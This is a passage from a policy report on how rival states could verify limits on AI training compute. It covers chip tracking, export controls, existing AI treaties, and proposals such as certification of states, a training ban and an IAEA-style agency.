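**Security features inside the chips.** Some chips run only approved system software. That software could sign a record of each job, listing the code and data used and the model produced. The verifier would read the records and test the model in a protected part of the chip without seeing the model. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this kind of confidential testing with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy group. But a flaw in the chip could expose the model, and such features have a mixed record. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Engineers often can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.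 A state would also have to trust chips that its rival may have designed.

**Network taps** are separate devices that would copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, which the verifier would compare with what the declared job should produce. The sample could contain parts of a model or users' private data, so both states would need to examine the devices and control where the data went. Capturing all the traffic between chips would mean redesigning the hardware around them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic where a data centre's chips connect to the outside world. Someone would still have to work out whether this raw evidence matched the declaration.

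**Power meters and other sensors** measure the chips from outside without reading any data. The verifier would estimate how much computing took place and check whether the declared jobs added up to that amount. To check that a declared job was genuine, it would rerun randomly chosen parts on secure computers. The meters reveal little, but the reruns require the model, code and data, which are an AI company's most valuable secrets. The estimates are also imprecise, which is a serious problem if inspectors must account for 99.9 percent of the computing. Several technical problems remain unsolved, and precise coverage might require a sensor for every chip.

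**Whistleblowers.** Governments could set up this layer of verification soonest because it needs no new technology. Employees would meet the verifier regularly and in private, and could earn rewards for reporting violations. Large projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. Employees might reveal more than the violation, so Baker and colleagues would restrict what they can discuss with the verifier. The US Senate has passed a bill that would offer people who report chip smuggling 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines, according to Mangalorean.com's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Reports would go to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls. The bill would also bar employers from punishing staff who lawfully report smuggling.

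**Interviews.** Inspectors would question staff about an agreed list of subjects and look for contradictions. This method is ready to use, and its main risk is that someone reveals an unrelated secret. Nobody knows how well interviews would work against a small, carefully chosen group that had prepared its story. Baker and colleagues advise against developing better lie detectors because governments could easily abuse them.

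**National intelligence.** Spies, intercepted messages and hacking can work without the other state's consent. Agencies have decades of experience with all three, but using what they learn may expose their sources, and countries with weak agencies have to rely on others.

The last three layers depend on people, but if AI systems take over more of the programming, fewer employees will know about a secret project.

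Some of the six layers could fail together. Records, taps and sensors all work best on chips whose location the verifier already knows, so one hidden building could escape all three. Three independent checks that each caught half of all violations would together catch 87.5 percent, but checks that tend to miss the same violations would catch fewer. One proposal, from Baker and colleagues, is to use chips or servers that stop working without regular permission. That would disable hidden machines too, but whoever grants permission could also switch off another country's computers. Baker and colleagues therefore propose requiring several parties to agree before any such shutdown.

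Their working paper draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews, not on trials of a complete system. They think states could eventually be confident in such checks, but expect that a capable state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

### Finding undeclared chips

Scher and Thiergart rely more on physical access than on new devices. Inspectors could start by visiting declared data centres, where they would count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. Governments would meanwhile track new chips from the factory. This would be intrusive, but it could begin before chip security improves, and Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. Their optimism depends on the assumption that governments badly want an agreement.

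They also advise governments to track chips instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. Hidden data centres may be hard to find, and several small ones can work together as one large one. Chips are also closer to what governments want to control, because a data centre matters only for what is inside it. Baker and colleagues similarly propose following random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, with satellite images and searches of suspicious sites only as supplements.

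Chips sold before tracking began are a problem for both plans. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them, but matched only about 15 percent of the total to specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace most of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for. That figure is a rough guess, and those chips may have thousands of innocent owners. Still, 10,000 chips like those in the table, or 1 percent of a million, could complete a 10²⁶ run in 290 days.

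The larger such a group of chips is, the easier it is to notice. Satellite images usually reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, which is roughly 10,000 H100s. One image-recognition program found every site above that size in its sample and missed the four smaller ones. At 1,000 chips, a data centre starts to resemble other commercial buildings, and 100 chips with their equipment fit in a 12-metre container. These estimates assume that nobody is hiding the site. If a government is hiding it, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a secret data centre with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They also note that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study using public information, and intelligence agencies may do better.

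A stricter limit makes hidden facilities a bigger problem. A group of 1,000 chips would need eight years to break a limit of 10²⁶, but only a month to break a limit of 10²⁴.

### Trials under American export controls

No two rival states have agreed to check each other's AI chips, but the United States already tries to find out where exported chips end up. It restricts sales to China, but smugglers resell chips through other countries. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rated methods that the American government could introduce within about a year. The ratings are judgements. Two of the methods are new, and nobody has used them to enforce export controls.

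| Way to check a chip's location | Effectiveness | Intrusion | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping documents | Low | Low | Fairly established |
| Visit by inspectors | High | High | Established |
| Remote video inspection | Medium | Moderate, mainly during setup | Fairly established |
| Random request to return a chip | High | Moderate | Novel |
| Response time to a known server | High | Low | Novel |

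With random return requests, an official would pick a chip by its serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send it to, for example, the nearest American embassy. This would cause little disruption, since data centres already replace faulty chips.

The response-time method limits how far a chip can be from a server by timing the chip's reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because ordinary network delays can cause it. The method also depends on keeping the chip's digital identity and the servers secure, and it can't locate a chip in a warehouse or on a ship. Researchers have built a basic prototype for the H100, and Nvidia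 has confirmed it is developing its own version. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers.

The established methods have problems too. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The prosecutors allege that the scheme used non-working copies of servers to satisfy inspectors after the real ones had left. The copies carried the expected serial numbers, so better records alone wouldn't have been enough. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should test whether equipment works instead of only reading its labels.

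The proposed US Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for verifying whether someone has illegally diverted them. Congressional leaders have agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which still has to pass, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. An industry association that includes Nvidia called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

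Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version of the bill a House committee approved in March would let officials choose "periodic" audits and would not require the audits to be random or at short notice. Predictable dates would allow cheating between visits, as in the inspection game described earlier.

These efforts could show whether location checks work at scale, but they have limits as a model for a treaty. The checks show where a chip is but not what it computes, and the information goes to the American government or an American company. China would be unlikely to accept location reports from servers that Nvidia runs, so a mutual agreement would need servers that both governments trusted.

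### Secrets inside a data centre

In Coe and Vaynman's theory, states can agree on limits when outsiders can detect a breach without learning much else. Large data centres partly meet this condition because, like uranium enrichment plants, they are few in number. But a trained model is a file, and a thief who copied it could use it immediately. One data centre may also serve a hospital, a bank and a defence ministry. As more of the economy depends on AI, the technology moves closer to the most difficult category in Vaynman and Volpe's scheme, in which military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is widespread.

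Baker and colleagues propose a secure set of computers that both sides guard. The verifier would provide and operate the machines, while the inspected state would control everything that left the room. The state could submit its model and data for testing, and only a short result, such as "compliant", would come out. An AI program might do the inspecting, since its operators could erase its memory afterwards. Baker and colleagues list building such a facility among the tasks that remain unfinished.

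A list of data centres is less sensitive than the models inside them, though an enemy could use it to choose targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The comparison is limited because both countries also had weapons that could survive an attack on the bases.

Two governments that both want an agreement may still disagree about how much checking is enough. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* recalls the 1963 talks on a complete nuclear test ban. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. They settled on a treaty that left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. The article argues that better analysis won't necessarily resolve such disputes over AI. Software that is better at spotting undeclared training runs may also be better at working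 out other secrets from the same records, which gives the inspected state a new reason to withhold those records.

The same article considers an agreement that would only require the United States and China to announce large training runs and let each other monitor them. Each would be warned of the other's runs without having to stop its own. This might appeal to two states that expect to stay roughly level. A state that expects a short lead to become permanent would gain little from warning its rival. As in the repeated game, even perfect detection might not deter it from breaking the agreement.

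Researchers from the US and China are working together on how to check limits on AI development. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) draws on past cooperation between the two governments to examine what they might achieve. The work doesn't commit either government to anything.

### Why a fixed limit weakens

A compute limit becomes less useful as developers learn to train equally good models with less computation. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a likely range of five to fourteen months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train now would take 10²⁴ in about four and a half years, or between three and eight years across the range. The 290-day run in the table above would then need 100 chips instead of 10,000. Satellites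 can usually find a facility that holds 10,000 chips, but one for 100 chips would be the size of a shipping container. The estimate uses data up to 2023, so it may not hold for newer models, and it measures how well models predict text, not how dangerous they are.

Faster chips have a similar effect, since they fit the same amount of computation into a smaller building. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that even data centres with about 5,000 chips may therefore need monitoring, because twenty of them would hold 100,000 chips. They suggest restricting the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. The group could still run a model that answers users' questions in text, but it would be of little use in a larger training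 run. Inspectors could check the connections without seeing any code, though they would need access to the building.

A limit on training also misses inference, the computation a model performs when somebody uses it. Many newer models give better answers when they use more computation on a question, and developers can improve a finished model with further training. One proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten compared sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for this later training. To control how states use models, Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the models inside closely monitored data centres. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers software that would screen every prompt and answer for forbidden research. Screening what millions of people ask would be much more intrusive than counting chips, and it would not cover a secret data centre.

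If training comes to need less compute, governments could lower the compute limit, but they would then have to find smaller facilities and monitor more owners. They could also restrict chip production or ban research that makes training more efficient. Chip production is relatively easy to monitor because there are so few factories, but research is much harder because testing a useful idea may take only a few people and a modest number of chips.

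The alternative is to let the limit rise with the industry. Baker and colleagues define large-scale work as thousands of chips that are high-end at the time, running for months, so the computation needed to reach the threshold grows as chips improve. Inspectors could keep concentrating on large, visible facilities, but models that were once at the frontier would eventually fall below the threshold. Baker and colleagues accept this because they doubt that any agreement can hold back a particular capability indefinitely. They expect verification to let governments understand new capabilities and prepare defences before they spread.

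## Existing and proposed oversight of states on AI

No two rival governments have agreed to let each other check how much AI training they do. By early December 2026, most of the binding duties states had accepted on AI were to protect citizens and set up regulators, while the United States and China had only loose understandings. The United States attaches conditions to its exports of AI chips, and other governments never agreed to these conditions but can't easily ignore them. The table sorts these arrangements by the four steps that any oversight of states needs.

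| Arrangement | Rule | Information | Judgement | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention | Protect human rights and democracy when using AI | States' own reports | Discussion among members | None specified |
| EU duty to appoint AI regulators | Name them by August 2025 | Notices to the European Commission | EU Court of Justice | Fine, after a second judgment |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue | None | Reports by scientists | None | None |
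| US chip controls | Keep chips and computing power from restricted users | Company records, customer checks, visits | US government | Refused licences, possible import restrictions |
| US–China understandings | Communicate about AI incidents; reportedly, keep humans in military decisions | Whatever each side shares | None | None |

### A convention with wide exemptions

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted a Framework Convention on AI in May 2024. Other countries can join, and the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel have signed, according to the Greek site Newsbeast. Countries that join must ensure that nobody uses AI systems to undermine democratic institutions, as TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* explains. They choose their own laws or other measures, depending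 on how likely and serious a risk is. This flexibility attracts members but makes a breach hard to prove. North Macedonia's justice minister welcomed it when the country signed, the local site Meta.mk reports.

The convention's rules apply to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a government can apply the same rules or address the risks in another way. The convention excludes national defence, and it doesn't require states to apply it to work that protects their national security. A government could therefore join and comply fully while secretly building military AI, however powerful.

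The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The European Parliament backed EU membership by 455 votes to 101, but EU governments still had to give final approval, according to the Ukrainian legal site Sud.ua. North Macedonia planned to compare the convention with its own laws before ratifying. The United States signed under President Biden. Ratification looks unlikely under President Trump, who opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports.

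A state that joins the convention must report on its measures to a conference of the members within two years, and periodically after that. The conference can make recommendations and help settle disputes, but it has no inspectors and can't impose fines. Outsiders can check whether a government has filed its report or passed a law, but they will find it much harder to check whether a police force has stopped using a biased system. If the convention has much effect, it will probably be in the way Simmons describes for human rights treaties, when citizens and courts use a ratified text against their own government.

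### Missing regulators in the European Union

The EU's AI Act gave every member state until August 2025 to name the national authorities that would enforce it. In November 2026, 16 of the 27 were still late, according to the Greek business paper Oikonomikos Tachydromos (2026). Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had named no authorities, and ten others had made provisional choices that still needed formal approval. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission to open formal proceedings.

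The Commission has already pressed some governments, including Estonia's, to set up AI supervision. ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework* reports that Estonia's justice minister, Liisa Pakosta, said the necessary decisions could come at the start of the next parliament's term. She blamed the delay partly on the EU, which had amended its AI laws in the meantime, and said she would prefer a single European supervisor.

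The Commission has acted against governments for the same failing before. It sent formal notices to 18 member states that had not appointed authorities under a law on data sharing, or had not shown that those authorities had the necessary powers, according to SAPO 24's *Comissão Europeia alerta para falhas na lei sobre governação de dados*. But a fine over the AI Act would take longer than one over a missed deadline for a directive. The Act is a regulation, which applies without national legislation, so the Commission would have to go to court twice to obtain a fine. The cases in The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* all concerned directives, on subjects from hydrogen to toy safety.

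Governments have also tried to soften the duty. In comments published by the Council of the EU (2026), Ireland asked for further consideration of either a German suggestion to extend the deadline or a pause before any infringement proceedings. The Commission would have to bring those proceedings against governments whose votes it needs for new AI laws. Kelemen and Pavone blame this conflict for weaker enforcement in general.

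Anyone can check whether a country has named a regulator, but that regulator may have no budget. The EU AI Act also excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it gives the European Commission no power over a defence ministry's military systems.

### Discussion at the United Nations

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It appointed the panel's 40 experts in February 2026 over American objections. They serve as individuals and summarise research each year without prescribing policy. The dialogue is an annual meeting of governments and others, and the first is planned for Geneva in July 2026. Neither body covers military AI or places verifiable duties on states.

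In November 2025, Chinese President Xi Jinping promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation that could set governance rules and might be based in Shanghai, according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. The United States has rejected attempts to regulate AI through international bodies.

A scientific panel can still help lead to binding rules, as cooperation on ozone research did in the 1980s, though in that case the home government of the largest producer of ozone-depleting chemicals already wanted limits.

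### Conditions attached to American chips

The United States decides who can buy most of the world's best AI chips, and has changed its conditions for sale several times. In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided countries into three groups. The rule allowed close allies almost free access and arms-embargoed countries none. Countries in between, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, faced national limits on computing power, as Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) explains. The government never enforced the rule, and the Trump administration formally repealed it in November 2026.

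The Trump administration has meanwhile allowed some chip sales to China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, changed how the bureau reviews licences for certain chips. Its conditions bind companies, not the Chinese government. Shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed half the amount shipped for use in the United States, and the recipient must screen remote users.

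A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 puts more pressure on other governments. Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips in foreign data centres, which the earlier controls did not prevent. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows a data centre will give companies from China, Macau or 21 other restricted countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. The threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the utilisation assumed in the previous section, 750 H100s would take about 39 days to perform 10²⁴ operations and just over a year to perform 10²⁵.

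Data centres that already provide a significant volume of computing to such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). The firm points out that the rule doesn't define "significant volume" or make clear whether operators must add up the computing they provide to different restricted customers. If operators don't have to, ten customers with 700 chips each might all stay below the limit.

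The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that chips will be diverted. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 45 countries now under such requirements. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* explains that officials reviewing these licences consider how effective the destination's own export controls are and how well its government cooperates with the United States on enforcement. A careful company in Malaysia can therefore lose access to chips because its government is lax, much as a well-run airline suffers when its regulator fails an FAA assessment. The Commerce Department will also monitor countries that tolerate evasion and may restrict imports from them, which would penalise a state directly.

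The United Arab Emirates gets better terms than China. Officials presume they will approve its licences, and some of its approved companies need no licence, while for most transactions with China they presume refusal.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, responded that his country doesn't enforce other countries' export controls but would help American officials check companies there. They had already inspected one data centre company, Megaspeed, in June 2025, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Malaysia's trade minister told data centres to comply. The Business Times' *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls* reports that shipments were stalling while companies worked out what the rule required.

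These reactions show that chip controls can win cooperation quickly, but the rule is less transparent than the FAA's ratings, which rest on a published checklist. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department can add countries to the list, but the rule doesn't set out a comparable test for leaving it. The rule also exempts American-headquartered recipients in the five countries if suppliers file monthly reports, which gives American cloud companies an advantage over local rivals. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that chip designers from some other countries, notably Israel, face immediate disruption unless they already have approval.

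More importantly for AI safety, the conditions govern who can use the chips but barely regulate how carefully they use them. An American company could train a dangerous model in Singapore without breaking the conditions.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that both governments included this point in their written summaries. Officials from the two countries had held their first formal talks on AI that May in Geneva.

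The next agreement followed Xi's visit to Trump in Washington in September 2026. The United States announced a channel for urgent communication about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026) reports that China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Two months later, the governments still had to settle the details of the incident channel, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

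Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. It was their third meeting of the year, and The Straits Times expected a fourth at the G20 summit in Miami in December (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The two governments gave different accounts of the Shenzhen meeting.

The American version comes mainly from the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. In a television interview the next day, he said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xinhua, China's official news agency, reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua's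 version describes a proposal by Xi and doesn't mention military decisions. VOA notes that no written statement after the talks included the agreement Bessent described. The 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons is narrower but better documented.

Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). In Shenzhen he also promised to block any international regulation that would stifle AI. The two positions are compatible if he wants a bargain with China without an international body to supervise it. Bessent said the military understanding was separate from the AI race, in which he said the United States had to stay ahead.

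Neither government can verify much of this. If AI agents from one country attacked a network in the other, the victim would know whether it had been warned through the incident channel, but neither government would know about an accident that the other had contained in a laboratory. Human involvement in military decisions is even harder to check, because the same drone can fly with or without an officer's approval, depending on software that no army would want to show a rival. The two governments could also disagree about what counts as "major".

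An officer's presence might not ensure human control either. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. If software gives an officer three seconds to accept a target, the software has in effect made the decision, even though a human took part.

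### How jurisdictional certification would work

*International Governance of Civilian AI*, a 2023 report by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies or models. This approach, known as jurisdictional certification, includes a penalty for states that fail certification.

The organisation would first agree minimum standards for regulating AI, for example that developers of advanced models must have a licence and bear liability for harm. Each state would write these into its own laws and apply them to its own companies. Auditors would then examine each state's regulator, including whether it has and uses the legal powers and staff it needs. States that passed would receive a certificate. Members would refuse to import goods from uncertified states if the goods' supply chains involved AI, and could also withhold inputs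 such as specialised chips from those states.

Trager and colleagues suggest that imposing these restrictions could be a condition of certification. A country that kept trading with uncertified states would risk losing its own certificate. This addresses the problem that every government would prefer others to bear the cost of punishing them.

The organisation would audit fewer than 200 governments instead of thousands of companies, and a developer's secrets would mostly stay with its home regulator. Trager and colleagues modelled the scheme on those used in aviation, shipping and finance, but each of these industries differs from AI in important ways.

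Aviation is the closest precedent, because ICAO audits states and other governments can refuse their flights. A similar ban on uncertified AI would be harder to enforce, because a model can be sent as a file, with no physical arrival to block. Customs officers can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a pump, and most manufactured goods may soon involve AI at some stage. Governments could more easily apply the ban to companies that sell AI services openly, but it wouldn't cover models that anyone can download.

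A port can inspect a ship directly, so a shipowner can't rely for long on a worthless certificate from a careless flag state. A country could similarly test each foreign AI model before admitting it, but such tests are still unreliable. Certification also penalises a careful developer for its government's failings, whereas a port usually releases a ship once the owner repairs it.

Evaluators for the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, have found laws easier to assess than conduct. Similarly, someone auditing a state's oversight of AI could read a licensing law quickly but might never learn which safety tests a laboratory had skipped. The FATF has also never put a G7 country on its lists of countries with weak controls.

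### Refusing a certificate to a great power

A refusal to the United States or China would matter most, because most of the leading developers are there. Suppose a medium-sized country gets AI services worth 100 a year from American companies, and the best certified substitutes would be worth 60. It would lose 40 by enforcing the ban. If better American regulation would be worth 200 to it, the ban makes sense only if it has more than a 20 percent chance of changing American policy. If the services instead came from a small supplier country and were worth 5, with substitutes worth 4, the ban would lose it only 1. Even if better regulation in the supplier country were worth only 20, the ban would make sense if its chance of success were above 5 percent.

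A certification body would therefore find it much easier to act against small states. If most members went on buying American services, the body would have to withdraw most of its certificates or ignore its own rules. Withholding inputs would also be difficult. American companies design most of the best chips, and Taiwan, which manufactures them, depends on the United States for its defence. China already faces restrictions on the best American chips, so threatening to withhold them would put less pressure on China than on a country with free access. A ban on Chinese goods would cost China far more, but it would also cost the countries that buy them.

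Governments have sometimes rejected a great power's product without condemning its regulator. In March 2019, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, China, the European Union and many others grounded the aircraft before the US Federal Aviation Administration did. Members of an AI organisation could likewise suspend one dangerous model without revoking its home country's certificate. This would harm them less than revoking the certificate, so the threat would be more credible, but they would have to judge the model themselves.

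Trager and colleagues partly address the problem of powerful states by limiting their scheme to civilian AI, so that no government has to open its military programmes. This makes it easier for great powers to join, but a government that disliked the rules could move a project into its defence ministry. Trager and colleagues also expect certification to develop as governments come to agree on the risks and on minimum standards.

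### A treaty to halt advanced training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wants states to stop the most advanced AI work because it expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. Its 2025 draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, centres on a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would regulate states, and each would have to control its own agencies as well as its companies.

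The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires monitoring of those above 10²². Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used about 20 times as much compute as the cap to train GPT-4. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. At the utilisation used earlier, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the cap, so the draft leaves a wide margin for hidden chips and better training methods. It also bans research that would advance superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify.

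The sanctions begin with trade and financial measures. As a last resort, they include sabotage and military force against a state or group trying to build superintelligence, even if it never joined the treaty. The most serious objection is that the states with the power to enforce such a treaty are also the ones it most restricts. Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is supposed to prevent. A government might also sign to slow its rival, then continue its own work in secret.

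MIRI's researchers concede that governments don't yet have the political will for the agreement. Their reply is that leaders who understood the danger would want it, because superintelligence would threaten the country that built it as much as everyone else. Some invented numbers show how much this belief matters. Suppose that an agreement is worth 60 to a government, winning the race is worth 100 and a catastrophe costs 1,000. If *x* is the chance that winning leads to catastrophe, a government that is sure of winning prefers the agreement when

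100(1 − *x*) − 1,000*x* < 60,

or when *x* is above about 3.6 percent. A government that puts the risk at 1 percent will race, and one that puts it at 5 percent will not, as long as it expects its rival to stop too. If the rival will race anyway, restraint leaves it exposed to a similar risk without the chance of winning.

The agreement would therefore need both governments to fear the technology, and each to believe that the other does. The American government's statements in November 2026 didn't suggest that it was afraid. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd. Some American politicians disagree, and Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

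### An agency modelled on nuclear safeguards

A less drastic proposal would let advanced training continue under international inspection. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for the most powerful systems. It would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could require audits, test whether the project met safety standards, and set rules for its release and security.

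This version would regulate the project, and the government's role would be to let inspectors in. The proposal doesn't say what would happen if the government refused. Under the IAEA's model, the agency's board would report the refusal to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. Iran has no veto, but it has still kept inspectors out of the nuclear sites bombed in June 2025.

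The nuclear bargain would also be hard to repeat. Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had no nuclear weapons and agreed not to acquire them, in return for access to civilian technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate disarmament. An AI agency that copied these terms, including the nuclear powers' exemption from full safeguards, would inspect every country except those with the most advanced AI projects. If it inspected them too, it would require more of the United States and China than the IAEA has ever required of a nuclear power.

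OpenAI's leaders think that tracking computing power and energy use could make their proposal workable. They suggest that, before any agency exists, companies voluntarily adopt some of the requirements and individual countries then impose them. They would also confine the agency to existential risks and let each country decide questions such as what an AI may say. Starting with companies and individual countries avoids waiting for a treaty, but it doesn't assure a rival that the rules are being kept, which is the main purpose of inspections.

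An agency could be useful to the two leading powers if each wanted to know what the other was doing and neither expected a decisive lead. Governments could begin by reporting large training runs and sharing information about accidents, as some verification proposals suggest. These steps would require less of governments than certification or a ban, but they would also prevent less.

### The case for waiting

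Some critics object to any binding international rules at this stage. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through society slowly enough for institutions to adapt. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few licensed developers, because that would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on the same few systems. They would rather gather better evidence and make society more resilient to accidents and attacks.

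Rules can entrench large companies even when nobody intends them to. An audit that costs $20 million a year would take 0.2 percent of revenue from a developer that earns $10 billion and 20 percent from one that earns $100 million. OpenAI's leaders proposed exempting models below a high threshold from such requirements, which protects small developers until they try to compete with the leading companies. OpenAI was already one of those companies, which is a reason to examine the proposal carefully but doesn't make the argument wrong.

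A ban could also preserve one country's lead over another. MIRI's draft would let people keep using current AI applications, so the United States could keep using models trained with far more than 10²⁴ operations, while a country without such models could not legally train its own. Such countries would have reason to repeat India's complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that it permanently divided the world into countries that already had the technology and those that could not have it. Access to the existing models might help, but these countries would still depend on the supplier's goodwill.

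Waiting for clear evidence of danger is also risky. Negotiations on the Council of Europe convention began in 2022 and took two years, and the text leaves out defence and has no penalties. A treaty with inspectors would probably take longer, so governments that waited might have nothing ready when the evidence came. They can reduce that risk now by testing ways to track chips and agreeing on what counts as an incident. Neither step would require them to accept limits or set a threshold that may soon be out of date.
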